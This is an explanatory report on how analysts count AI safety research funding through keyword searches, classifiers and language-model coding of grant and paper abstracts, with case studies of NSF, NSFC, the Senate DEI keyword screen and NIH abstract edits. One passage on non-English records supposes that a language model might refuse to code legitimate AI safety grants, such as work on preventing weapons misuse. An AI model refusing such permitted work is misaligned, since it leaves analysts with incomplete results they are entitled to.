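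Freyman, Byrnes and Alexander (2016), in *Machine-learning-based classification of research grant award records*, blame the objectives' word profiles, which were short and vague. According to the earlier presentation, NSF staff may also have assigned the official labels somewhat arbitrarily, and fundamental research is hard to connect to a public purpose. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been correct tags, and the team expected better results if experts judged the tags.

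AI safety is more like the objectives than like archaeology, because it too depends on the purpose of the research, which the abstract may state in only one sentence. The software was also worse at assigning disciplines in computing than the table suggests. When Alexander and colleagues ran it on awards from NSF's division for information and intelligent systems, which funds much of the agency's AI research, it labelled 12 per cent of them as "Rehabilitation and Therapeutic Professions" and 9 per cent as health administration. The profiles came from a list of university courses, which may have had no close match for much of this research.

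### Tracing grants through their papers

An analyst can classify papers instead of award abstracts, then look up the grants those papers acknowledge. This applies the classifier to the kind of text it was trained on. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex add-on describes a free file, updated monthly, that labels AI papers in OpenAlex as safety-related or not. The analyst would collect the award numbers from the safety papers' funding information and look them up in NSF's database.

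Many grants have no recorded papers. Jones and Habermann (2025), in *Leveraging the Global Research Infrastructure*, searched for papers linked to 211,012 NSF awards from 2004 to 2021. They used NSF's own repository, where grant holders must deposit their papers, and CHORUS, which gathers funding information from publishers. They found no paper for 56 per cent of the awards. Smith and colleagues combined similar sources for 525,927 awards going back to 1960 and matched 42.7 per cent to at least one publication.

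A grant with no matching papers may still have produced research results. Authors forget to name their grant, mistype its number or publish after it has ended, and publishers don't always pass the information on. Jones and Habermann found more than 19,000 awards with papers in CHORUS but none in NSF's repository. Matching may be harder for AI than for other subjects, because the CHORUS reports cover journal articles and much AI research appears at conferences. But Smith and colleagues found that match rates for computer science have risen since about 2008, while those for the social sciences have fallen.

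The classifier also misses some safety papers, which reduces coverage further. If 44 per cent of safety grants had a recorded paper and each had only one, ETO's recall of 80 per cent would mean finding 35 per cent of all safety grants. Grants with several safety papers would be more likely to be found, so the method favours large and productive projects.

The delay is a serious problem for a young field. Of the awards that began in 2014, 59 per cent had no recorded paper after three years and 41 per cent still had none after seven. Recording has improved, but 36 per cent of the 2018 awards still had no recorded paper after three years. Niekum's award on human preferences began in September 2025, so a count made in 2026 could easily miss it. A chart of grants traced through their papers would show safety funding falling in the latest years even if it was rising.

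Tracing also produces false matches, because researchers often list every grant that supported them. Suppose a grant on computer hardware led to 20 papers, none of them about safety, and the classifier wrongly tags 2 per cent of papers. If its errors are independent, it has a 33 per cent chance of tagging at least one. Counting every grant with at least one tagged paper would add many unrelated grants. Requiring a quarter of a grant's papers to be about safety would remove nearly all of these, but it would also exclude a broad grant that paid for one important safety project.

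In *Recategorising research*, Porter and colleagues acknowledge that a paper doesn't always belong to the same category as its grant, and describe a filter that removes doubtful pairs. Someone tracing safety grants could read the award abstracts instead of using a filter, since there would be far fewer of them. The confirmed grants would also be useful as training examples for a classifier that works directly on award abstracts.

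## Language models that read and code abstracts

A general language model needs only a written definition, whereas CSET's classifier needed labelled articles. The definition is usually a rubric, which describes each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. A short program sends the model the rubric with one record at a time. The model replies in a fixed format, such as a label, a confidence score and a one-sentence reason, and the program saves each reply as a row in a table.

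A rubric can contain instructions that a word list can't express, such as "Tag the award only if making AI systems safer is a main aim of the proposed research. Ignore statements about student training or benefits to society." These instructions are meant to exclude awards that mention trustworthy AI only as a wider benefit. Researchers can change the definition by editing the rubric and rerunning the program, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels.

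Language models are cheap enough to code whole databases. Companies charge for them by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If the rubric, title and abstract total 1,500 tokens, coding 55,794 records would take about 84 million tokens and cost about $25 at an illustrative price of 30 cents per million. A person who spent three minutes on each abstract would need about 2,800 hours. People still have to check a sample of the labels, which is now likely to cost more than the coding itself.

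### A tracker of 55,794 conference papers

The most relevant large example covers research papers, not grants. A public tracker released in 2026 used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

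- AI safety, with a focus on the most advanced models and on misaligned goals
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored it on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the paper. Users with a stricter definition of safety could drop papers with low scores.

The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Six subdomains account for almost nine-tenths of the safety papers.

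| Subdomain | Usual meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to act as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Barriers against harmful use | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 |
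| Eleven others | Includes monitoring (53), scheming and deception (34), and control (9) | 267 |

The tracker's makers acknowledge that the boundaries between safety and explainability, truthfulness or fairness are fuzzy. Where the boundary with explainability is drawn could change the safety total considerably, because many researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. If a stricter reader moved half of the interpretability papers to the explainability class, the safety share would fall from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent.

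The makers also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They left this out because language models judged it poorly and even human judgements were sometimes contradictory, so the total can include narrow papers with little bearing on such risks.

The developers revised the prompt until they considered the classification fair, but the published account gives no precision, recall or rate of agreement with human coders. In 2019, the model tagged nine of roughly 3,000 papers, so the false-alarm rate that year was at most about 0.3 per cent, even if all nine were wrong. The rate could be higher for recent papers, since many more of them deal with language models and mention safety in passing.

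The figures put no such limit on how many safety papers the model missed, and there were so few in 2019 that missing a handful from that year would change the growth rate a lot. If the model missed nine safety papers from 2019 and none from 2026, the true growth in the share would be about half the 25-fold increase the tracker reports. The tracker publishes its rubric and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone could look for missed papers by reading a sample from the explainability class, where they are most likely to be.

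The tracker also searched the full texts of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations and funders, and a language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to a listed organisation, and 120 acknowledged Open Philanthropy. In 2026 only 150 of 954 papers had a confirmed link, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Public agencies probably funded many of these papers. Adding NSF and the format of its award numbers to the list would be an easy way to find the grants behind them.

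### Coding education awards with GPT-4

In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to sort NSF awards for education research from 1990 to 2020 into theoretical, practical and balanced projects. They compared the model's labels with those of human coders and examined how each type of project related to the researchers' later publications.

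The model coded 8,642 of the 8,715 awards. The team dropped the other 73 because 41 had no abstract, 19 had fewer than 40 substantive words after cleaning, and 13 described only administrative matters. Less than 1 per cent of awards were dropped, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to code NSF awards. Short abstracts were harder to code. Among those with fewer than 100 words, 18.6 per cent needed a second look, compared with 9.4 per cent of the longer ones.

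The prompt includes rules against classifying a project by isolated keywords. The model must not call a project theoretical merely because the abstract uses "framework", "model" or "theory", or practical merely because it studies students or classrooms. A project counts as balanced only if the abstract explicitly links theory and practice. A safety rubric could include a similar rule against tagging an award merely because its abstract contains "robust", "risk" or "trustworthy".

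The team arrived at this wording through three trials, which also show how sensitive the results are to the prompt. In the first trial, the model wrongly labelled 38 of 240 awards (15.8 per cent) as balanced because their abstracts mentioned both theory and practice. After the team required an explicit link between the two, this error fell to 6.9 per cent of 320 awards. But the model then labelled some practical projects as theoretical because their abstracts used the language of measurement. The team revised the prompt again, and reviewers accepted 356 of the next 400 labels. Using the first prompt on the whole database would have noticeably inflated the count of balanced projects.

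GPT-4 also gave each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. The team provisionally kept the 7,681 labels that scored at least 0.80. It sent the other 961 awards back to the model with a stricter prompt to compare the two most likely labels. This left 280 awards, about 3 per cent of the total, for two human reviewers. They agreed on 83 per cent of these, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Twenty-eight awards remained too vague to label.

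For the main check, two experts coded 600 awards without seeing the model's labels. GPT-4 matched the final human label on 522 of them, or 87 per cent.

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 85% | 87% |
| Practical | 88% | 94% |
| Balanced | 87% | 76% |

The "balanced" label is probably the best guide to how a model would do on AI safety, because it depends on how the parts of an abstract relate to each other. GPT-4 missed about a quarter of the balanced awards and wrongly gave the label to 18 of the 438 others, or 4 per cent. Because balanced projects are common, these false positives lowered precision only slightly. If safety projects made up 6 per cent of a set of AI awards, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 54 per cent.

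Some of the study's other numbers don't add up. The steps used to select the awards leave 8,428, not the reported 8,715. Those steps already exclude 73 awards without usable text, yet the team later dropped the same number before coding. The final totals for the three categories are possible only if all 567 low-confidence labels were "balanced", but the study describes them as a mixture. The table for the 600-award check is consistent, so the accuracy figures are more reliable than the totals.

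### Funding notices and human readers

A keyword search followed by human reading is still a reasonable choice when the search returns only a few hundred records. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) used this method on notices of funding opportunity, which US agencies post to invite grant applications. They collected 40,514 notices posted between 2009 and 2024 by agencies other than defence and intelligence agencies, and searched them for 13 AI terms from White House guidance. The search returned 633 matches, and they kept 407 (64 per cent) after reading them.

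Many of the false matches came from text unrelated to the grant, such as a mention of machine learning in a standard appendix. A notice can also name a technology because the agency doesn't want to pay for it. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency excluded "black box concepts" such as machine learning from a programme on water pollution. Searching with a word list can't distinguish such an exclusion from an invitation to use machine learning, but a person can, and a language model usually should be able to.

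Language models would be more useful for the 39,881 notices that the search left out, since nobody is going to read them all. Bateyko and Levy acknowledge that their terms don't cover everything. Their list doesn't include "large language model", although they found that it often appears alongside "artificial intelligence", which is on the list. Having a model read even a few thousand of the unmatched notices would show whether the search had missed many relevant ones.

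The study covers AI in general and doesn't count safety funding. It also can't show what agencies paid for, because notices come before awards. NSF and the National Institutes of Health are missing from the dataset, probably because they publish their notices elsewhere. But the notices include safety work in places where an analyst might not look, such as a 2024 State Department grant to reduce the risks of using AI to design chemicals. Only nine of the 407 notices set explicit conditions on how recipients could develop or use AI.

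### Repeating the coding and checking the reasons

Unlike a keyword search, a language model may give different results on the same file, because many systems choose their words partly at random and companies replace old versions. Analysts therefore need to record the exact version they used. Gao and colleagues name the model only as GPT-4 in their account of the coding, although OpenAI has released several versions under that name. Kimura-Ida, who used a language model to translate Japanese grants, gives an identifier with the release date. A downloadable model is even safer, since the analyst can keep a copy.

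Small differences between versions of a model could easily look like a trend in funding. For example, if 600 of 10,000 awards are about AI safety, a new version that changes 2 per cent of all labels would relabel 200 awards. If most of those changes go in the same direction, the safety total could rise or fall by almost a third with no change in funding. Coding every year with the same version, and recoding the old years when switching to a new one, prevents this. The tracker uses one model for all eight years, so its trend doesn't have this problem.

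Switching to a different classification system can matter even more. In *When AI Classifies*, Cheng and Schintler (2026) compared the AI-assisted topics in OpenAlex with the human-maintained journal categories in Web of Science, another database. The two systems classified largely different sets of publications as public administration.

Storing the model's reasons makes these differences much easier to investigate. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a one-sentence explanation and a short phrase from the proposal as evidence. A program can check that the phrase appears in the abstract. A reader can sort the reasons and look for a repeated mistake, such as tagging every project that mentions factory safety. Keyword lists and classifiers based on word weights can show only which words affected the result.

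The model's stated reason does not prove how it reached its answer. Gao and colleagues' prompt lists the label before the explanation. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if it followed that order, the written explanation could not have influenced the label. Asking for the evidence first would at least make that influence possible. The confidence score also needs checking against human judgement, because the model generates it too. In this case the score was informative, since reviewers accepted 139 of 150 high-confidence labels, or 93 per cent. However, the reviewers could see the model's labels, which tends to produce more agreement than independent coding.

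### Records in other languages

A language model can often read a grant abstract in its original language, so an analyst can apply one English rubric to Japanese or Chinese abstracts without translating them. This avoids some translation errors, but the model may still apply the rubric differently in each language. A simple test is to have the model code a few hundred abstracts in both the original and a translation, and count how often the labels differ.

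Kimura-Ida measured similarity between texts, not labels, but she found that Japanese projects and their translations mostly had different closest matches, which gives some idea of the risk. She concludes that her method works for broad comparisons between funders but is less suitable for fine distinctions, and deciding whether a robotics project is mainly about safety requires a fine distinction.

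In her study, safety restrictions also prevented the language model from translating a small number of texts. She translated these with a conventional program and left them out of the main analysis. A model might likewise refuse to code an AI safety grant, such as one on preventing AI from helping to build weapons or break into computers. If the program recorded a refusal as "not safety", the count would miss some of the most relevant grants, so refused grants need their own category and a human reader.

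The definition needs more care in Chinese because *anquan* means both safety and security, as "seguridad" does in Spanish. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) treats safety as protection against broad harm from accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the AI systems themselves. The two overlap, because the report counts resistance to adversarial attacks as safety, but not the protection of a model's files from theft. A model using a rubric based only on the word *anquan* would accept grants on either safety or security.

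### China's natural science foundation

*AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (Sixth Tone, January 2024) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, judged that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, including through the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). The article adds that a new grant programme on the safety and evaluation of generative AI, announced in December 2023, might signal a change.

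*The State of AI Safety in China*, which followed in May, lists three NSFC calls for proposals with some safety content. The calls are evidence of what the foundation offered to fund, but the report doesn't present a search of the grants the foundation awarded.

| Money on offer | Research directions on safety | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million yuan in total (about $400,000) | 2 of 6 | Aligning large models with human values; automated evaluation |
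| 20 million yuan in total (about $2.8 million) | 1 of 11 | Data poisoning; adversarial examples; fairness |
| 2.6 million yuan per project (about $360,000) | 1 of 19 | Value alignment and bias in speech models |

If NSFC divided the money in the first two calls equally among their directions, and funded one project under the third call's safety direction, safety would have received about 5.4 million yuan, or $750,000. That is only slightly more than one average research grant from the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation, so Concordia AI's judgement seems fair for money that NSFC had explicitly set aside for safety. The report does describe the first call as NSFC's first for projects on value alignment, and concludes that national science funding was paying more attention to safety.

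The calls can't show how much safety research NSFC supports through general grants, where researchers propose their own subjects. Coding the awards would help, but the foundation's public database appears to offer abstracts mainly for finished projects. Grants from recent calls could therefore take several years to become searchable.

The total also depends on how one classifies explainability research. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* invites proposals on "explainable and generalizable" AI, and the explainability projects would usually count as safety under ETO's definition. But the guide also encourages uses of AI in physics, biology and materials science. The programme's 2026 directions, listed in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), include neural networks with built-in geometric symmetries and a platform for managing data. A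 model given only the programme's name might tag all of these projects as safety, whereas one given the individual descriptions would probably reject many of them.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the report found 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The article mentions no new assessment of NSFC and notes that these figures measure published research, not funding.

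## The US Senate committee's keyword screen of science awards

For a 2024 report, Republican staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee searched NSF awards that started between January 2021 and April 2024 for terms tied to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include and support underrepresented groups. They listed 3,483 awards worth over $2.05 billion. The list is a useful test of keyword searching because outsiders have checked it, whereas they don't seem to have checked the individual awards behind any of the AI totals above. A search for AI safety awards would use the same NSF abstracts and face many of the same problems.

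### From 32,198 awards to 3,483

The staff downloaded the descriptions of 32,198 awards from USAspending, the federal government's spending database. They counted the most common words and phrases, picked out those they associated with DEI, and added terms from two existing glossaries. The final list had 699 terms in five categories: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. Some terms, such as "critical race theory", have only one likely meaning, but others are ordinary words, including "status", "barrier", "historically" and "female".

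| Step | Awards left |
|---|---|
| Download all the descriptions | 32,198 |
| Keep awards with at least one term | 29,099 |
| Remove awards with only one term | 25,981 |
| Apply a formula that looks for whole phrases | 12,295 |
| Again remove awards with only one term | 6,580 |
| Search for words with several meanings and remove scientific uses | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 awards and remove 31 | 3,483 |

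The first search matched 90 per cent of all the awards, so the result depended almost entirely on the later steps. The staff required a second term, hoping to exclude projects that used a word in a scientific sense, such as a study of the diversity of biomes. This removed only 11 per cent of the matches, because abstracts are long and the list contains many common words.

The formula removed far more. It accepted the phrase "cultural bias", for example, but not "cultural" and "bias" in separate places. The staff still found research on the diversity of black holes among the remaining awards, so they searched for ambiguous words such as "black" and "barrier". They write that they then removed awards "without true scientific purpose", but presumably they meant awards that had one. They didn't publish the formula or the full list of ambiguous words, so nobody can repeat these steps exactly.

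In the last step, the staff read every award over $1 million and some smaller ones, which together made up 62 per cent of the money. They rejected only 2 per cent of what they read.

### The committee's case for the list

The staff argue that NSF should choose projects on scientific merit, and that the Biden administration pushed the agency towards politics. A White House task force had told science agencies to consider diversity and inclusion in "all aspects of science planning, execution, and communication". The staff accept that Congress sometimes requires NSF to reach communities with fewer resources, but say these awards went further.

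The Senate Commerce Committee staff's best examples are awards with an obvious main purpose. The committee's press release *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research* cites one clear match, a $99,791 award to the Georgia Institute of Technology for a project on "racialized privilege" in science classrooms. The staff also found that listed awards rose from 0.29 per cent of new awards in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2024.

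Senator Ted Cruz, who led the investigation, wanted NSF to stop this funding, and a long list of awards strengthened his argument. He released the full database in February 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* reports that he asked for "significant scrutiny" of the awards in it.

### What other readers found

The blogger Scott Alexander read the abstracts of 100 awards he chose at random from the database. In *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, he reports that 40 fitted the label, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit.

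He explains his coding rule mostly through examples. He did not count an ordinary research project as "woke" for including a sentence about outreach to minorities, but he called it borderline if its topic might seem political, such as a nasal spray against COVID-19. He also called science careers events borderline if they included only such a sentence, and "woke" if they dwelt on underrepresented groups.

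Scott Alexander did the check in an hour, with no second reader. The 95 per cent confidence interval for his 40 per cent figure runs from 31 to 50 per cent. Even if every borderline award belonged on the list, precision would be only 60 per cent. Alexander agrees with Cruz that the government had funded a lot of worthless work of this kind, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the errors.

He rejected 40 per cent of the awards he read, whereas the committee's staff had rejected 2 per cent. The likelier explanation is that the staff accepted awards for their outreach sentences and he did not. The staff also concentrated on large awards, which may have fitted the label more often. But if that were the explanation, and all the awards they read and kept were correct, about two-thirds of the unread ones would have to be wrong. Since the rule for accepting an award can affect the result, an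 analyst who reports having checked safety awards by hand should publish that rule.

Scott Alexander estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of all NSF awards in the period fitted the label. His sample suggests a little more, since 40 per cent of 3,483 is about 1,390 awards, or 4.3 per cent of those screened. If his rate also held for 2024, the committee's 27 per cent would fall to about 11 per cent. The Trump administration's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), an executive order issued that August, repeats the uncorrected figure, citing a study as claiming that more than a quarter of new NSF grants went to DEI.

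The House Science Committee Democrats published a longer critique, but they had an interest in discrediting the list and did not estimate an error rate from a random sample. The committee's senior Democrat sent the critique to NSF's director with a letter urging him to disregard Cruz's findings (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges NSF to Ignore Inflammatory Cruz Report*, 2025).

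The Democrats' staff sorted the listed awards by the NSF division that funded them. Only 26 per cent came from the divisions for education and training, which make most of the awards aimed mainly at widening participation. The Democrats conclude that most of the list had some other main purpose. This fits Scott Alexander's result, but a division is only a rough guide to a project's purpose. The staff also found that 14 per cent of the descriptions were duplicates. Many of these are probably projects that NSF split among several universities, so the list contains fewer separate projects than awards.

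Some of the Democrats' own figures have the weakness they criticise. To argue that the list threatened important research, they report that $217 million of the listed money went to awards containing the term "artificial intelligence". But that search would also match a $5 million project on racial and gender equity in AI education, one of the Senate staff's main examples of DEI spending.

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, looked for false matches by asking one of the models behind ChatGPT to explain how each of the roughly 3,500 awards fitted the committee's themes. Its reporters then read the awards for which the model found no connection, along with many others. This method finds false matches quickly, but it can't give an error rate because the reporters deliberately looked where mistakes were likely.

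None of these checks measured recall. Before the database was public, James E. Moore, a retired engineering professor who shared many of the committee's concerns, predicted in Minding the Campus' *Division, Extremism, and Ideology at the National Science Foundation* that there would be more false matches than the staff had presumed but very few misses. His prediction may be right, because the first search was broad, but the later steps removed more than 25,000 of its matches. Someone would have to read a random sample of those to find out.

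### Sentences about benefits to society

Scott Alexander attributes about 90 per cent of the false matches to sentences promising that a project would help women or minorities. Applicants have good reason to include these sentences, because NSF judges proposals on both scientific merit and "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. Undark (2025) traces the requirement to Neal Lane, who led NSF in the 1990s, and Congress wrote it into law in 2010. The law lists seven goals, including economic competitiveness, national defence, public understanding of science, and greater participation by women and underrepresented groups. Applicants choose which goals to address, and many choose the last.

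One listed award, to Villanova University, is for research on how fluid moves around the brain during a concussion. Its description also includes plans for a Girl Scouts day and a high school academy for underrepresented minorities. This outreach has no bearing on the research, but a keyword search gives words about either one the same weight.

The committee's list of awards included a project to make self-driving vehicles safer, according to Michigan Public's *Sen. Ted Cruz's list of 'woke' science includes self-driving cars* (2025). Futurism quotes a line from the project's description about lowering "mobility barriers" for the elderly and for people with "disabilities". The committee's keyword list contains "barriers" and "disabilities", so this one line could supply the two terms needed to pass the early steps.

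Some of these passages are standard text from the funder or the university. ProPublica found that NSF's standard description of an infrastructure programme, which includes "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity", appeared in more than two dozen of the listed awards. Heather Wilson, a former Republican congresswoman who heads the University of Texas at El Paso, told a House hearing that probably every application from her university mentions its legal status as a Hispanic-serving institution. A search for "Hispanic" would therefore return the university's research on unrelated subjects such as graphene.

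The broader impacts rule is also a reason to doubt the reported rise from 0.29 to 27 per cent. Applicants were already writing outreach sentences in 2021, so the search should have matched many awards from that year. A ninetyfold increase in three years is hard to believe, even if NSF's priorities and applicants' wording changed. USAspending may have held less text for the older awards. An analyst could check this by comparing the length of descriptions from each year.

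### Technical words with political meanings

The other main cause of error was scientific vocabulary. "POC" can mean people of colour, but in a project on medical sensors it meant "point of care", the place where a patient receives treatment. The committee's list also matched descriptions of "highly diversified" beetle horns, female leopard seals and the energy barriers that polymers must overcome to form crystals. In an AI award, it matched "biased" in a statement that neural networks rely too much on image texture and too little on shape.

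Ambiguous words caused far fewer false matches than outreach sentences in Scott Alexander's sample, so removing every ambiguous word from the list would still leave most of the false matches.

### Promises of safe and trustworthy systems

A keyword search for AI safety awards could easily produce both kinds of mistake. Here is an invented abstract: "This project will design a low-power chip for image recognition. The results will contribute to safe and trustworthy autonomous vehicles." The research is about energy use, but the second sentence contains two safety terms.

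The problem may be smaller for safety than for DEI. AI safety is not one of the seven goals in the law, so applicants have less reason to mention it, although it could fit under public welfare or national defence. Nobody seems to have counted how often abstracts promise safe and trustworthy systems. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI awards, 60 were about safety. If a tenth of the other 940 made this promise, a search for those words would add 94 false matches.

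### Four remedies and their cost in recall

Standard passages are easy to exclude when their wording is identical. Many NSF award descriptions end with the same sentence about the agency's mission and review criteria, and a script can find and delete any sentence that recurs across dozens of awards. This can lower recall slightly, because deleting the standard description of a safety programme could remove the only safety words from some of its awards. An analyst should therefore select that programme's awards by programme code first.

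Outreach sentences are harder to remove because each applicant words them differently. Cutting off the end of the abstract doesn't work either. In the Villanova award, the outreach comes in the middle, before the technical goals, so this would delete the goals and keep the mention of the Girl Scouts. A language model could separate the two, but removing all statements of benefits would lose projects that mention safety only there, such as work on proving software correct. That matters only if the definition includes projects whose main aim isn't safety. Any saved list of passages also needs updating, because applicants and agencies reworded abstracts after the screen.

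The committee's staff twice required awards to match several terms, but perhaps 40 per cent of the awards on their list were still wrongly included. Related words tend to occur together, as in "women and underrepresented groups" or "safe and trustworthy", so two terms may come from a single promise. Requiring the terms to appear in different sentences would be a better test. Both tests miss awards that state a safety aim only once, especially those with short abstracts. The OECD's rule misses fewer of these because it accepts a single unambiguous term, an exception the Senate staff's screen lacked.

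**Searching titles only** would exclude the Villanova award, whose title mentions only fluid and concussion, but would keep the beetle project, whose title contains "diversified". Of the four rules, it probably reduces recall the most. In the earlier test of six titles, it missed two of the five awards that might count as safety. It would also have missed *Supporting Talent with Aligned Resources for STEM Students*, an award that Scott Alexander judged to fit Cruz's label, because the title contains none of the committee's 699 terms. A safety search for "align\*" would match that title, however.

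Reading every match loses only the genuine awards that readers reject by mistake, though it can't recover any that the search missed. One person could read the whole list in 35 hours at Scott Alexander's speed, or in about 174 hours, a little over four working weeks, at a more careful three minutes per award. The House Democrats suggest recording each award's primary and secondary goals and noting which activities are included to satisfy the broader impacts rule. For safety awards, this would separate the chip project from research on making vehicles safe.

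The best way to correct a list of this size is to read the awards. At the hearing, Wilson similarly accepted word searches as a way to rule out large numbers of awards before people look at the rest. The stricter rules are still useful for deciding what to read first. An analyst could start with awards that have safety terms in the title or in several sentences, then read a random sample of the other matches to estimate how many of those are genuine safety awards.

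## When applicants and agencies change their words

Analysts usually want to know how large safety funding is and whether it is growing. To measure a trend, a tagging method needs error rates that stay about the same from year to year. Vocabulary drift, a change over time in the words used for the same kind of research, can make those rates shift.

A keyword list might find 45 of the 60 safety awards in one year, a recall of 75 per cent. If applicants then switched to other words and recall fell to 50 per cent, the list would find only 30 of the next year's 60. The count would drop by a third, although the agency had funded just as many safety projects. If the true number had risen to 90, the list would have found 45 again, and the count would have shown no growth. The number of false hits can also change, because a safety word may become popular in unrelated projects.

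Political pressure, new research and writing software can all change the wording of abstracts.

### Ending grants by keyword

The Senate committee's word list soon affected researchers directly. In a lawsuit by University of California researchers, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification* (2025) quotes NSF's acting head as saying the agency had used "keyword searches and analytics" to identify grants to terminate. NSF's public list of terminations had nearly 1,700 entries by June 2025, and 238 of the titles contained "equity" or "equitable".

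NSF later told the court that it had taken its terms directly from the Senate report, according to the University of Florida's Office of Educational Research's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026). NIH used a shorter list with variations of each term. CP24's *White House admits it used keywords related to diversity, gender and COVID-19* (2026) reports that the agencies admitted in signed court filings to screening by keyword. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut spending, described using ChatGPT as well as keywords.

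In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the order to restore grants that agencies had ended over DEI, because the terminations probably violated free speech. It reversed the order for grants ended by form letter without a specific explanation, because the lower court probably lacked jurisdiction over that claim. In November the Supreme Court rejected the government's appeal of orders to restore roughly a billion dollars in grants, according to LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

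Despite these rulings, applicants now know which words can put a grant at risk. Some of these words are common in research on AI fairness, which ETO and the Federation of American Scientists include in their definitions. "Discrimination" is on the list NSF used, so someone studying discriminatory hiring software has a reason to write about "reliability across user groups" instead. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers are doing this, but there is detailed evidence from health research.

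### Edited summaries at the National Institutes of Health

NIH reports its spending in more than 300 categories, using software that reads the titles, abstracts and aims of its awards. Under guidance issued in March 2025, NIH staff were to have "DEI language" removed from awards that contained it but did not support DEI activities. NIH was therefore changing the same text its software used to count research. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the summaries of continuing awards before and after these reviews.

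They searched the summaries for 235 terms that NIH reportedly used in a later screen of applications. Of 5,461 awards that contained at least one term in fiscal year 2024 and had a continuation abstract in 2025, 39.7 per cent no longer contained any. The share a year earlier was 0.08 per cent, or 4 of 5,242 awards. In 2025 it was 27.8 per cent for continuations issued on time and 54.6 per cent for those more than 90 days late, which suggests that the reviews held up some awards until the text had changed.

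Among summaries that used the terms in the sense the reviews targeted, Xie and colleagues found that 40.6 per cent lost their matches. Only 2.4 per cent did when every match was incidental, such as "a minority of cells", so whoever edited the text was paying attention to meaning.

This kind of editing lowers precision as well as recall, because it removes many genuine matches but few incidental ones. Suppose a search finds 60 genuine awards and 40 incidental ones. At these rates, about 36 genuine and 39 incidental awards would remain, and precision would fall from 60 to 48 per cent.

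Edits can also remove words that nobody was targeting. When every mention of students in an award's summary shared a sentence with a term on the Senate list, 76 per cent of the revised summaries still mentioned students, compared with 95 per cent when at least one mention was in a sentence without a listed term. The phrase "safe AI" could disappear in the same way if it shared a sentence with "underrepresented groups".

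### What happened to the official count

The study followed NIH's category for research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Among continuing projects in the category, 773 of the 778 with unchanged summaries (99.4 per cent) kept the label in 2025. Only 44 of the 281 whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population (15.7 per cent) kept it, although all 281 were still funded.

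NIH's published total for the category fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion. Much of this was a real loss of awards. But in the slightly narrower set that Xie and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of the net fall came from continuing projects that lost the label after such an edit. Someone reading only the published totals would have mistaken these for funding cuts too.

It is harder to tell whether the research itself changed. Reviewers read a random sample of 50 projects that had lost the label and judged that 42 had met the category's definition in 2024. They also compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming the population. In 49 of these, the edits had recast an aim or another part of the study, and in 20 they had changed only the wording. Two of the three reviewers had co-written the study, and agreement on how the summaries had changed was only moderate.

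Read alone, 63 of the 70 new summaries no longer met the definition, so NIH's software was classifying the edited text correctly. A careful person or a better language model would usually have reached the same result. An analyst could tell that something was missing only from the earlier text or an outside record, such as a clinical trial listing. The study found 17 projects that had clearly involved a minority population before 2025 and then lost the label, and eight still had a trial that named the population and was listed as recruiting or active. AI safety has no equivalent register, so an analyst would have to wait for research papers.

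Political pressure can change how scientists describe their research and what they study. Xie and colleagues describe a survey of scientists whose NIH grants came under attack in Congress in 2003. About half said they had removed risky words from later titles and abstracts, and 17 per cent said they had dropped studies.

The same vocabulary had spread quickly in the years before the reviews. The share of new NIH awards containing at least one of the 235 terms rose from 6.4 per cent in 2015 to 15.8 per cent in 2024. It rose by a similar amount among scientists who had grants throughout the period, so much of the increase probably came from the same scientists changing their wording. The share at NSF rose from 29 to 38 per cent over roughly the same years.

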